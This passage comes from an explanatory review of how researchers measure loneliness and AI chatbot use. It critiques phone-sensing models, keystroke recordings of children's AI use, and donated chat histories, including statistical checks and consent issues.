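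Wu and colleagues computed 76 features for each of the 14 days before students filled in the ULS-8, in weeks 7 and 17. They fed the resulting 1,064 numbers per student into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts students by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had their phone unlocked for more than four hours on day 3, and predicts the average score of the students who end up in the same branch.

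To test the model, the researchers trained it on two-thirds of the students, predicted the scores of the other third, and repeated this for each third. They kept removing the least useful feature until the error stopped falling. The best midterm model used six features, five about the screen and one about travel speed. The best end-of-semester model used eleven.

### Comparing the models with a guess

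The mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores, was 3.29 points at midterm and 3.98 at the end of the semester. Wu and colleagues give these errors as "out of 32", but ULS-8 totals run from 8 to 32, so the range is only 24 points. If a student scored 18, a typical midterm prediction would be about 15 or 21.

The simplest alternative is to predict the average score for everyone. If scores follow a bell curve, the error is then:

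error from guessing the average ≈ 0.80 × SD

Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison or the standard deviation (SD) of their students' scores, but other studies indicate the likely spread. *Modeling social interaction dynamics measured with smartphone sensors* reports an SD of 0.58 per item on a 20-item UCLA loneliness scale. The table converts this and three other figures to the ULS-8 range.

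| Group | SD in ULS-8 points | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Doryab and colleagues' students, start of semester | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Doryab and colleagues' students, end of semester | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Participants in the study of phone-sensed interactions | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Adults in the MIT and OpenAI trial | 6.2 | 4.9 |

The midterm model beats guessing only if the SD was above about 4.1, and the end-of-semester model only if it was above about 5.0. The first three figures are probably a little low, because averages over 20 items vary less than averages over eight. Even so, if the Melbourne students' scores varied about as much as the Pennsylvania students' scores, the phone data added little or nothing.

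The published errors may also be too low. Wu and colleagues chose the number of features that gave the smallest error and then reported that error, so chance influenced which result they reported. Chance can have a large effect with 1,064 features and only 88 students. If the features were all independent and unrelated to loneliness, about 53 would still correlate with it significantly at the 5% level, and the strongest correlation would typically be around .35.

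The researchers also gave a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the phone data from one sensor at a time and asked it to fill in the ULS-8 as the student would at the end of the semester. Its average error ranged from 7.4 points with screen or battery data to 11.1 with typing data, nearly always because it overestimated loneliness. When the researchers added the student's midterm data and answers, the error fell to between 5.2 and 7.2, which was still worse than guessing the average for any group in the table.

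Using each student's midterm loneliness score as the prediction would probably have worked much better. If the SD was 5 and scores ten weeks apart correlated at .75, the error would have been about 2.8. The language model was given that score, so the phone data seem to have made its predictions worse. Newer models may do better, but they should be judged by whether they beat the same simple rule.

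Doryab and colleagues compared their results with guessing. They sorted students into high and low loneliness, counting scores above 40 out of 80 as high. Their best model classified 80.2% of students correctly, while calling everyone lonely would have been right for 58.5%. However, they had tried 120 combinations of sensors and reported the best one. With all seven sets of features, accuracy was 74.1%. With a more standard method of choosing features, it averaged 56.7%, no better than guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that their method works, but results that depend so heavily on one step of the analysis need to be tested on new data.

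Bluetooth features alone gave 55.6% and calls averaged over the semester gave 55.2%, both slightly worse than guessing, although these signals seem closest to social contact. Similarly, neither of Wu and colleagues' final models included any feature from calls or messages.

### A model can only learn the questionnaire

Both teams trained their models to reproduce questionnaire scores, so the models also reproduce the questionnaires' faults, including the effect of current mood on people's answers. Suppose students in a low mood stay in bed with their phones and also exaggerate how lonely they have been. A model trained on their scores will predict more loneliness for students who spend time in bed with their phones, even though this behavior is a sign of low mood. The prediction is an estimate of what the student would have answered, though it can look more objective than the questionnaire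 because it comes from sensors.

The ULS-8 includes the item "I am an outgoing person", so a model could also lower its error by detecting outgoing students, who may well go out more, without detecting how lonely they feel. Training models on experience-sampling answers instead would avoid some of these problems but would require many prompts per person.

### Who is lonely, and who has become lonelier

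These models are trained on differences between people, but researchers studying AI use usually need to know whether a person became lonelier after starting to use a chatbot.

Suppose a model trained on many students predicts loneliness as 14 points plus 0.8 for each hour of evening screen time. Ruth normally spends three hours on her phone each evening, so her predicted score is 16.4. She then starts spending two more hours a night on it talking to a chatbot, and the prediction rises to 18. It would rise by the same amount whether the chatbot comforted her, isolated her or had no effect.

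This makes existing models especially risky for research on AI. Screen features dominated Wu and colleagues' midterm model and remained the largest group at the end of the semester, when the researchers also listed battery drain and typing speed. Chatbot use affects all of these directly. Researchers who measured loneliness with such a model could find that AI makes people lonelier simply because using AI involves using a screen. To avoid this, they would have to leave out every feature that chatbot use can change by itself.

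Doryab and colleagues did try to predict change. Their best model correctly classified 88.4% of students as less lonely, more lonely or unchanged. They report that guessing "unchanged" for everyone would have been right for 69.3%. But they also write that only 13 of the 160 students moved between high and low loneliness during the semester. In that case, guessing "unchanged" would have been right about 92% of the time, more often than the model. The 69.3% and 92% figures can't both describe the same group, unless the students with usable data were very unusual.

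The categories are also crude. A student whose score rose from 40 to 41 counted as "more lonely", while one whose score rose from 42 to 60 counted as "unchanged". The best model used each student's behaviour averaged over the whole semester, so it could identify the kind of student whose loneliness changed, but it did not compare a student's behaviour in February with their behaviour in April.

*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to compare two periods of a person's phone and wearable data, with at least 50 days between the two assessments. The models also receive the person's answers to a short questionnaire. They describe how sleep, activity, movement and phone use changed, and classify symptoms as improved, worsened or unchanged. The system matched or outperformed models trained on other people's labelled data. It covers depression and anxiety, so how well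 it would work for loneliness is unknown. It also counts a one-point change on a seven-point scale as improvement or worsening.

Phone use and loneliness may be only weakly linked within one person. Ji and colleagues cite a study that recorded phone and social media use and found mostly small, non-significant within-person links with later depression, anxiety and social isolation. The links also vary between people. Cerit (2025) calls the relationship between media use and mental health "highly individualized".

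In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) forecast the severity of 215 Dartmouth students' depression and anxiety symptoms from the previous week's phone data. Their best overall result was a macro-F1 of 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common severity levels equal weight. Predicting "normal" every time would score about 0.19. Telling deep-learning models which student each record came from raised their scores by more than 0.3. A student's identity doesn't show what happened in the past week, so the models may have used it to estimate the student's usual severity, or to interpret the same behaviour differently for different people.

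Sensors can't easily show the direction of an effect either. In data from an earlier Dartmouth study, *The relationship between loneliness and depression* found that high evening screen time was associated with 1.45 times the odds of greater loneliness, and high overall phone use with 1.50 times the odds. But *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* cites studies in which people who used the telephone, Facebook or WhatsApp more were less lonely. Loneliness may lead people to use their phones more, and phone use may help people stay in touch, but hours of use alone can't distinguish these effects.

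### New people, places and years

A model is of little use if it works only for the students it was trained on. Doryab and colleagues tested theirs by training it on all but one student, predicting that student's loneliness, and repeating this for each student. This tests the model on new people, but all of them attended the same campus in the same semester. Some of the patterns they found depended on details such as when students last locked their phones in the week of 15 March 2017, which may reflect that university's timetable.

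Wu and colleagues had data from the same students at midterm and at the end of the semester, but they report a separate model for each and report no test of the midterm model on the later data. None of the six features in the midterm model appeared among the eleven in the end-of-semester model. Both models included total time unlocked, but for different days. They suggest that the signs of loneliness became more complex as the semester went on. Unstable selection from 1,064 noisy features would produce the same result and seems at least as likely.

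Studies of depression suggest that models predicting loneliness may not work well on new groups of people. Ji and colleagues describe a study in which location data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students. They also cite a project that combined four yearly studies of students and found that models for detecting depression performed very differently on other datasets than on the one they were developed on. Loneliness models have had less testing of this kind, and a model developed on a campus would also have to work for people who have jobs or children, or who don't spend time on a campus.

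### What sensing costs, and who pays

Sensing apps need permission to collect a lot of data, and Doryab and colleagues also asked students to keep Bluetooth and Wi-Fi on and to carry a charged phone and Fitbit at all times. If a device's battery dies during a party late on Saturday, its data won't cover the rest of the party.

*Digital Phenotyping via Passive Network Traffic Monitoring* (Mahmood, David and colleagues, 2026) reports that iPhones and Android phones both restrict continuous background monitoring by outside apps, and that built-in tools such as Apple's Screen Time give only daily or weekly totals. Some researchers therefore collect phone data only from Android users, as Zhang, Camargo and colleagues (2025) did in *Nomophobia, Psychopathology, and Smartphone-Inferred Behaviors in Youth With Depression*.

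Much of the data never becomes usable:

| Study | People who joined | People with usable data |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Melbourne students | 151 | 88 (58%) |
| The Android study of young people with depression | 41 | 27 (66%) |
| A large study of adolescents cited by Mahmood and colleagues | 4,754 | 1,463 (31%) |

Wu and colleagues lost more than four students in ten to missing data or dropout, even though they required only seven days of data out of 14. If these students were lonelier, or had let their phones run down because they were having a bad week, the model's data left out the most important cases. Filling in missing values can also cause problems. Doryab and colleagues replaced them with −1, which lets a model use the fact that a phone was switched off to predict loneliness.

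People who refuse to join leave no data, so the effect of their absence is harder to estimate. In the Android study, participants who were more comfortable with phone sensing also tended to be more afraid of being without their phones. If that holds elsewhere, volunteers for sensing studies will be unusually attached to their phones, which is a problem for research on how much time people spend on them. Payment attracts people who might otherwise refuse, and the Android study paid 100 Australian dollars plus up to 126 more for answering daily questions. But money is unlikely to persuade someone who is hiding an affair or an immigration problem to share their location.

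Phone sensing also collects data about people who never joined the study. Doryab and colleagues asked students for the phone numbers of the relatives and friends they contacted most. They also used how often each Bluetooth device appeared to distinguish the student's own devices from those of partners, roommates and classmates, and from those of strangers. Their microphone software stored only labels such as "voice" or "silence", which is much better than keeping recordings, but a roommate's voice still contributed to the data. The researchers describe getting the students' consent but mention no one else's. The on-screen text in *StudentSense* is even more intrusive because it can include both sides of a conversation.

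Researchers can limit the harm by processing sound on the phone and deleting it immediately, by replacing Bluetooth addresses with codes that change every day, and by not collecting text. Each step also removes useful information. With codes that change daily, for example, researchers couldn't tell whether Ruth was with the same friend on Tuesday and Friday or with two strangers.

### Do people behave differently when a phone is watching?

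Passive sensing should cause less reactivity than repeatedly asking people how lonely they are. But participants still know about the app. Doryab and colleagues told their participants the purpose of the study at the first appointment, so a student might have deliberately gone out more.

Some students in a study by Mahmood and colleagues avoided monitoring more directly. They said afterwards that they had temporarily switched the system off for activities they considered private. The system routed their phone traffic through a private network for two weeks and recorded when and how heavily they used the internet, without reading any content. Of the 38 students who agreed to take part, 29 supplied valid data. People may be especially likely to hide intimate chats with an AI companion, so a study of AI use could miss its most important sessions even among willing participants.

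Researchers could check for reactivity by comparing the first days of sensing with later weeks, when people have probably stopped thinking about the app. A better check would use records from before people joined, such as the times of past conversations stored in a chatbot account. If people's chatbot use dropped on the day they installed the sensing app, the app would be a likely cause.

### Linking AI use to sensed social contact

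No published study seems to have linked recorded AI use to social contact measured by phone sensors. The closest experiments recorded or controlled AI use but relied on participants' own reports of their social contact.

Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to give up AI and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. The extension also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers all their devices, so it could detect someone who switched to the phone app. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% kept to the rules. The researchers had good evidence of when people stopped using ChatGPT, but they had to ask participants how many people they had met.

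In a 28-day French experiment, Fréget, Reshef and Senik found that people assigned to hold a daily personal conversation with AI ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the group also spent less time in person with friends and family. People can count dinners more reliably than they can rate a month of feelings, though demand effects are still possible. Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI survey measured both chatbot use and social contact with the same questionnaire.

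To close this gap, a study would need the start and end times of AI sessions on every device a person uses, but not the text of the chats. Network traffic like that recorded by Mahmood and colleagues can reveal broad categories of app and might be enough to identify visits to a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *What your phone knows could help scientists understand your health* describes a project that went further, gathering screenshots, location, step counts and certain typed words together, and Maheux (2026) applies passive sensing to young people's AI use. Screenshots would capture nearly everything about a chat, but they would intrude much more on privacy.

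Contact is harder to measure. If Ruth's close friends agreed to install the app too, Bluetooth could show when they were near her without tracking strangers. Sound detection on her phone could add evidence of conversation, as long as it ignored periods when a chatbot was speaking. Asking her at a few random times a day who she was with would show how often the sensors were wrong, and asking how lonely she felt would cover what they can't detect.

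To find out whether AI use reduces contact, researchers could record everyone for two weeks and then block AI for a random half for another two. The numbers needed are large. Suppose sensed time with people varies from day to day with an SD of 100 minutes, days are independent, and people's true averages shift between the two fortnights with an SD of 30 minutes. The SD of the measured change per person is then:

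√(2 × 100² / 14 + 30²) ≈ 48 minutes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 minutes a day, the researchers would need usable data from about 370 people in each group. If only 58% of participants supplied it, as in Melbourne, they would have to recruit around 630 people per group, plus the friends whose phones are needed to detect the contact.

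## Recording children's AI use on their own devices

Some parents already run software that records how their children use AI. Aura, an American online-safety company, sells a monitoring app that parents install on a child's phone or tablet. The app includes an optional keyboard that records what the child types and in which app. The keyboard works on iPhones despite Apple's limits on monitoring by outside apps.

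Researchers at Aura and the University of North Carolina published two studies of these recordings in 2026, one on how long children used AI and one on what they typed. Neither study measured loneliness or any other aspect of wellbeing.

### A few children account for most of the time

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured the time that 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 spent in AI apps between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third (31.9%) had used one, including 50% of 15- to 17-year-olds, 20% of 10- to 12-year-olds and 9% of 8- and 9-year-olds. ChatGPT was by far the most popular app, but 7 of the 17 apps with at least ten users were marketed for companionship.

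The median user spent about 11 seconds (0.18 minutes) a day on AI. For a child with the average 141 days of data, that adds up to 25 minutes in seven months. The mean was 2.37 minutes a day, 13 times the median, because a few children used AI far more than the rest. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, more than the 1,036 lightest users combined. The published quartiles imply that the most active quarter of users accounted for at least 88% of the time.

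Because use is this uneven, the average effect can be tiny even if a few children are seriously harmed. If AI made the heaviest 2% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. A trial that recruited from all users would need about 157,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that average effect. A trial that recruited only the heaviest 2% would need about 63 per group to have the same chance of detecting the effect on them.

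Extreme users can also distort an analysis. The heaviest user alone accounts for about 13% of the variation in minutes of AI use among all 2,072 users. If those minutes really belonged to a parent who had borrowed the tablet, that one mistake could noticeably change the result of fitting a straight line between minutes and loneliness. Comparing bands of use, such as under a minute, 1 to 30 minutes and over 30 minutes, would be safer.

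The study doesn't show how many children are heavy users. Its abstract mentions a small group using AI for over 40 minutes a day, but the 40-minute figure seems to be the mean for weekend days plus three standard deviations. The same calculation for all days gives 34 minutes.

### What children typed

Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysed what 3,363 young people typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. They grouped the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. A language model then labelled each user-app-day with one or more of 11 themes. For each theme, the last column of the table gives the number of user-app-days with that theme divided by the number of children who had at least one.

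| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of children | User-app-days per child with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool, such as for homework | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
| General role-play | 9% | 18% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Talking to AI as a friend | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
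| Practice for real social situations | 3% | 15% | 2.4 |

More children had talked to AI as a friend than had used it for sexual role-play, but those who did sexual role-play returned to it far more often. The share of user-app-days therefore doesn't reliably show how many children use AI for a given purpose.

Older teenagers mostly used AI as a tool. Tool use appeared in 80% of user-app-days at ages 16 and 17, compared with about half among children under 12. Violence appeared in 6% to 8% of the older group's user-app-days and 15% to 24% of the younger group's. Sexual role-play appeared in 11% to 19% of the younger group's user-app-days, while sexual and romantic role-play each appeared in 2% to 8% of the older group's.

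Part of this difference arises because older users have more homework chats, which lower the share of everything else. But the published totals suggest that a difference remains when violence is counted per user, with 16- and 17-year-old users averaging about one user-app-day with violence each and users under 12 averaging between 1.5 and 2.4. A few heavy users could still be responsible, because ten-year-olds contributed only 1,196 user-app-days in total and the most active child of any age contributed 364. Most children under 12 also don't use AI apps, and those who do may be unusual.

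User-app-days with violence contained the most words, which Maheux and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater engagement. Part of this pattern arises because a single violent message was enough to label the whole day, so days with more messages had more chances to get the label. If every message had a 1% chance of mentioning violence, a day with 6 messages would have a 6% chance of being labeled and a day with 200 messages would have an 87% chance. The label is also broad enough to cover a punch in a superhero story.

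### What the recordings miss

Both studies left out AI use in web browsers and by voice, as well as chatbots inside other apps, such as Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 20% of American teenagers reported using Meta AI, and another survey of young people in which 31% used My AI.

Figures for Google's chatbot, Gemini, suggest that the gap is large. In the first of those surveys, 23% of teenagers reported using it. The app-time study recorded only 60 children using it, which would be less than 2% of the teenagers in the sample even if all 60 were teenagers. The survey came later, when AI use was probably higher, but much of the difference may be due to children using Gemini in a browser. If children do homework on a laptop and chat with companions on a phone, phone recordings will also overstate companions' share of their AI use.

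The recordings contain none of the chatbots' replies, so researchers cannot tell whether a child who types a violent line started the scene or is responding to one the chatbot started. They also cannot tell whether a chatbot encouraged a distressed child to talk to a parent or kept the conversation going.

Some users may not have been children of the recorded age. Parents supplied the year of birth, and eight users in the keystroke study were listed as one year old. Maheux and colleagues suggest typing errors or shared family devices as explanations. They combined everyone under ten into one group of 98, but an adult's role-play on a shared tablet would still count as a young child's.

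Missing data are harder to deal with. Children could turn the keyboard off at any time, so a day without recorded AI use could mean that the child didn't use AI or that the keyboard was off. Suppose a 13-year-old has six bad days and eight good ones in a fortnight. She talks to a companion app on all six bad days and four of the good ones, but turns the keyboard off on the bad days so her parents won't see those chats. Her data would show AI use on half of her good days and none of her bad ones, the opposite of the real pattern.

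Typing in other apps would at least show that the keyboard was on at some point that day. Researchers in the app-time study required at least 14 days of keyboard data per child, including 10 school days, which excluded 1,730 of the 8,218 children with any keyboard data. This removed children with very little data but couldn't show whether the others hid particular chats. Maheux and colleagues expect that children were more likely to turn the keyboard off for explicit conversations, so the true amount of such use is probably higher than they found.

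### Checking the labels

To test the labels, two people each read 200 user-app-days, 40 of which they had in common. On those 40, they agreed on 96.1% of the individual decisions about whether a theme was present. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most themes are rare and two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

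The average kappa was 0.704, which implies that the coders would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance. They achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement over chance, which is reasonable for judgements like these.

The researchers then settled the coders' disagreements and compared the language model's labels with the agreed labels for all 360 records, which gave a macro-F1 of 0.807. A theme's F1 combines precision, the share of flagged records that have the theme, and recall, the share of records with the theme that the model flagged. Macro-F1 is the average across themes. If precision and recall were both 0.8 for emotional support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness, about 260 of the 1,292 user-app-days flagged for it would be wrong, and the model would have missed about as many. The overall percentage would still be about right, but a researcher who used the labels to identify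 lonely children would often pick the wrong ones.

The model may be less accurate on rare themes. If the 360 records were a random sample, only about 11 would have involved that kind of emotional support, too few to measure accuracy well.

Correct labels would not measure loneliness either. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some young people may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. If Maya spends a lonely evening on a story about dragons, her messages may not show that she is lonely.

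### Who agreed to the recording?

When parents install the app, they accept Aura's terms and privacy policy, which state that the company may use deidentified, aggregated data for research. An ethics board waived the usual requirement for researchers to ask parents for consent and children for assent (their own agreement). To grant the waiver, the board had to find that the research posed minimal risk, would not harm participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably go ahead otherwise.

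The waiver has scientific advantages. It kept people from opting out because of the study's subject, and children could not change their behaviour to suit researchers they didn't know about. But they may have behaved differently because their parents were monitoring them. Maheux and colleagues write in the app-time study that the approach "removes self-selection bias". That claim is too strong, because the sample included only families who chose to buy the app and children who chose to use the keyboard.

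The ethical case is weaker for studying what children type than for studying how many minutes they spend in an app. A child who accepts a keyboard because a parent wants it has not agreed to let researchers study sexual role-play or messages about loneliness. Parents' interests can also conflict with their children's, such as when a child writes about being gay or about violence at home. The text may still identify people after names are removed from the account, since a child may type a friend's name or a school. It is also debatable whether the research needed a waiver, because the app-time study cites evidence that young people are keen to share deidentified data for research on their wellbeing. Asking them would probably have produced a smaller and less representative sample, but most researchers accept that limitation.

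To protect privacy, the researchers collected no personal details beyond the year of birth and used OpenAI's models under an agreement that OpenAI would not retain the text. They invented all the example messages in the paper, combining features of many real ones, because nobody had given permission to be quoted. This was right, but it means readers can't check the labels against anything a child actually wrote.

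### The company's interest in the results

Five of the eight researchers on the app-time study worked for Aura, as did six of the nine on the keystroke study. Some also held shares or share options. Aura sells parental monitoring, so it benefits when parents worry about AI.

The journal papers are more measured than the company's publicity. In December 2025, the company led with the finding that 42% of children's AI use was for companionship and that 37% of this involved violence (Aura, 2025). Multiplying the two gives about 16% of all use, close to the 15% in the keystroke study. The number of children and days suggests that both used the same data, but the journal paper led with tool use.

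An earlier press release, Aura's *Kids Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Sex and Romance* (2025), based its headline on a 36% figure that covered only conversations with companion chatbots. Aura's *Kids and AI* (2025) also reported that children's messages to companion apps averaged 163 words. In the keystroke study, which included many of those apps, the median was 6.75 words per message and the highest average was 124. The samples differed, but Aura may also have counted several messages as one.

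Not every error made the results more alarming, since one understated how many children used AI as a tool. When the keystroke study came out, Aura (2026) announced that 62% of "kids" did so, but that was the share of user-app-days, and the share of children was 83%.

### What it would take to study wellbeing

Researchers would have to link each child's recordings to repeated measures of how that child felt. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that Maheux has called for this kind of study, to learn whether vulnerable young people seek out AI or whether AI use contributes to later problems. A UK government report, DSIT (2026), found a lack of good causal evidence and recommended adding records of digital use to studies that already follow children over time. Those studies could show how lonely children were before they started using AI.

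Aura has already collected some linked data in TECHWISE, a three-month study of children aged 8 to 17 described in *Technology Effects and Child Health* (Kollins, Flannery and colleagues, 2025). Parents give consent and children give assent, and each child needs a device that nobody else uses. Children complete the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start and every month, and rate their mood, stress and sleep every day. The researchers can compare these answers with the share of screen time each child spends on AI apps, including companion apps. The registry entry, Aura's *Technology Exposure and Child Health*, lists 912 participants and an end date of April 2026, but no peer-reviewed results on AI and loneliness seem to have appeared.

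TECHWISE handles consent and shared devices better than the two published studies do, but it may have too few heavy users to detect harm from heavy use. If a third of the 912 children used AI apps, the heaviest 2% of users would be about six children. The daily questions don't cover loneliness, so the study can't show whether children felt lonelier on days when they used AI more. The first planned analysis compares different children at the start of the study, so it can't show whether AI use came before any harm. Kollins and colleagues acknowledge that installing the app may change how children use their devices, since parents may set new limits. They also acknowledge that no independent researchers helped develop or run the study.

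A better study would recruit heavy users, add one daily question about loneliness, and record when the keyboard was off. Independent researchers would analyse the data, and parents would not see their child's answers. The study would also need an emergency plan that ensures someone reads suicidal messages quickly, because researchers who can link such a message to a named child can get help to that child.

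Researchers can study many questions about wellbeing without reading children's conversations. In *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths*, young people uploaded daily screenshots of their phones' screen-time reports, which the researchers compared with results on a test of cognitive control. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring* describes an app that recorded the seconds spent in each type of app but no messages. Either method could show whether a child's AI use rose before or after their loneliness did, if it separated chatbots from other apps. Researchers would need the conversations only to find out what kind of use was responsible, and they could ask for those separately.

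## Donated chat histories and browsing records compared with what users say

Some adults will agree to give researchers their conversations for a few dollars. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated chats, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, so the researchers could compare what people said about their chatbots with what they typed. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

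### Three measures of companionship

The amount of companion use depended heavily on how the researchers measured it:

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Main purpose, chosen from a list | 11.8% of people chose companionship |
| Keywords describing the relationship | 51.0% of people used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" |
| Donated chats | 80.3% of sessions involved emotional or social support |

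Some people may not want to admit that they use a chatbot for company, or may not think of their use that way. But the three results would differ even if everyone answered honestly and accurately.

The question about main purpose allowed only one answer, so someone who used Character.AI mostly for fun and sometimes for comfort would count under entertainment. The keyword question allowed several answers and, according to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. People with no strong view may have copied one of these.

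The 80.3% is a share of sessions, so a few frequent users may account for part of it, as with the shares of user-app-days in the study of children's typing. They can't account for all of it, because 80% of the donors who named entertainment as their main purpose had at least one session with emotional support.

The label also seems to cover fiction. In one of the supplement's examples of emotional support, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which is presumably part of a story. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used a different set of donated transcripts and removed very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. This left 47 of 57 transcripts from Replika but only 98 of 496 from Character.AI.

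Zhang and colleagues had a language model summarise each session and another classify the summary. Three people checked a sample and agreed with 93% of the classifications on average. They judged whether the labels fitted the sessions, so their agreement doesn't show that sessions labelled "emotional support" were about real problems.

Two of the paper's figures cannot both be correct. It reports that 92.9% of all donors had at least one companionship session, but that only 47.8% of donors whose main purpose was not companionship had one. Both figures could be true only if about 86% of donors had named companionship as their main purpose, yet about two-thirds named entertainment.

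The 11.8% figure probably understates how many people use Character.AI for company, but they probably talk to it about their own troubles less often than the 80.3% figure suggests.

### Companionship and wellbeing

People who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 points lower on the seven-point wellbeing scale than others who used chatbots just as intensively. People who described their relationship with the chatbot in companionship terms scored 0.32 points lower. Among donors, each standard deviation increase in the share of companionship sessions was associated with a wellbeing score 0.27 points lower.

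The result from the donated chats is the best protected against shared-method bias, because a bad mood on the day of the survey can't change what someone typed months earlier. It still doesn't show that AI companionship lowers wellbeing, since unhappy people may seek out AI companions.

The size of the link also depends on what the researchers adjust for. People who reported more intensive use had higher wellbeing, perhaps partly because the intensity scale includes a question about being proud of using chatbots. Adjusting for the size of people's social networks and leaving out intensity reduced the 0.48-point difference to 0.22.

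Zhang and colleagues also found that companionship was more strongly linked to low wellbeing among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them. Both results came from the main-purpose question, which put about 133 people in the companionship group. Neither was significant when the researchers used the keywords instead. When they used the chats, the result for intensity was not significant and the model for disclosure produced no estimate.

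In the published model, each standard deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with about 0.36 points more wellbeing for people with small social networks (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 points more for people with large ones. Stanford HAI, by contrast, reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. The link between companionship and wellbeing did not differ detectably by network size, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

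### How people donate their chats

Zhang and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension that exported a person's Character.AI conversations to a file. Participants could review the file and delete passages on their own computer before uploading it. They received $4 for the survey and another $20 for the chats.

Researchers can also obtain data through the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT data and upload it to a donation website. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations and small extra sums for other files, and did not collect the file with names and contact details.

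Some studies ask for a user's complete chat history, while others let users choose which chats to share. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) collected complete account exports from 36 undergraduates for $10 each, which prevented them from sending only the chats that made them look good. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a commercial data provider paid users for their chats and removed direct identifiers before passing them on, so the researchers did not know who the donors were.

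Donated chats are less prone to reactivity than chats recorded for a study, because people wrote them before anyone asked to see them. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with frequent users of WildChat, a service whose users know that their conversations will be shared. The donors' conversations were more than twice as long, at 6.0 exchanges against 2.6. People may keep conversations short when they know others will see them, but they may also use WildChat for different things than their own ChatGPT accounts.

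Long histories can show patterns that a survey would miss. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked the donated conversations of 766 people to their scores on the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. Loneliness or isolation came up in 2.2% of conversations among people with at least moderate symptoms and 0.8% among the rest, or about five versus two in a history of 240 conversations. The more depressed group also had a larger share of its conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% compared with 9.7%).

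These differences are too small to identify individuals. The best model that used only people's language found 48.7% of those with at least moderate symptoms, and 34.1% of the people it flagged had such symptoms. In this sample, it would flag about 280 people, about 185 of them wrongly, and miss 100 of the 195 who had such symptoms. The histories go back much further than the two weeks that the PHQ-8 covers, which may have weakened the link between the two. The researchers also had not validated the language model's labels, including the one for loneliness.

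### Who donates?

Only 21% of the Character.AI users donated chats. The supplement compares donors with non-donors, but its text contradicts its table. The text describes donors as more intensive users, while the table gives intensity a coefficient of −0.57, so more intensive users were less likely to donate. The table's caption matches the coefficient, so the mistake is almost certainly in the text.

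The odds of donating fell by about 43% with each extra point of intensity, with the other characteristics held equal. Donors also had lower wellbeing than non-donors, disclosed more to chatbots, had used them for longer and were more often single. The donated chats therefore under-represent the heaviest users, perhaps because they had more they wanted to keep private or more chats to check before donating. The chats also over-represent people who confide in chatbots, which may have raised the share of sessions with emotional support. Having to install an extension and handle data files probably also put off people who were less comfortable with computers.

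### The Heckman correction

Companionship can be correlated with low wellbeing among donors even if the two are unrelated among all users. This would happen if unhappy people donated only when they had something to say about their companion, while happy people donated for the $20. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this kind of bias with a Heckman correction.

1. A model estimates everyone's chance of donating from facts that the researchers know about donors and non-donors alike.
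2. For each donor, the model estimates how strong the unmeasured reasons for donating must have been. Someone who donated despite a low estimated chance probably had strong reasons that the researchers didn't measure, such as great trust in science.
3. The researchers add this estimate to the wellbeing model as another predictor. If people with strong unmeasured reasons to donate tend to have lower wellbeing, the model adjusts for it.

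The supplement gives the equation for the first step:

z = −0.52 + 0.07 × length of use − 0.11 if male + 0.45 if non-binary − 0.01 × age + 0.32 if single

The chance of donating is Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve below z. The estimate in the second step is λ = φ(z) / Φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

If Ruth is single and has used Character.AI for an average length of time, her z is −0.49, which gives her a 31% chance of donating and a λ of 1.13. A man of 45 in a relationship has a z of −1.08, a 14% chance of donating and a λ of 1.59. If λ had a coefficient of −0.5 in the wellbeing model, the model would predict that donors like Ruth score 0.57 points below similar people in general, and that donors like him score 0.80 points below.

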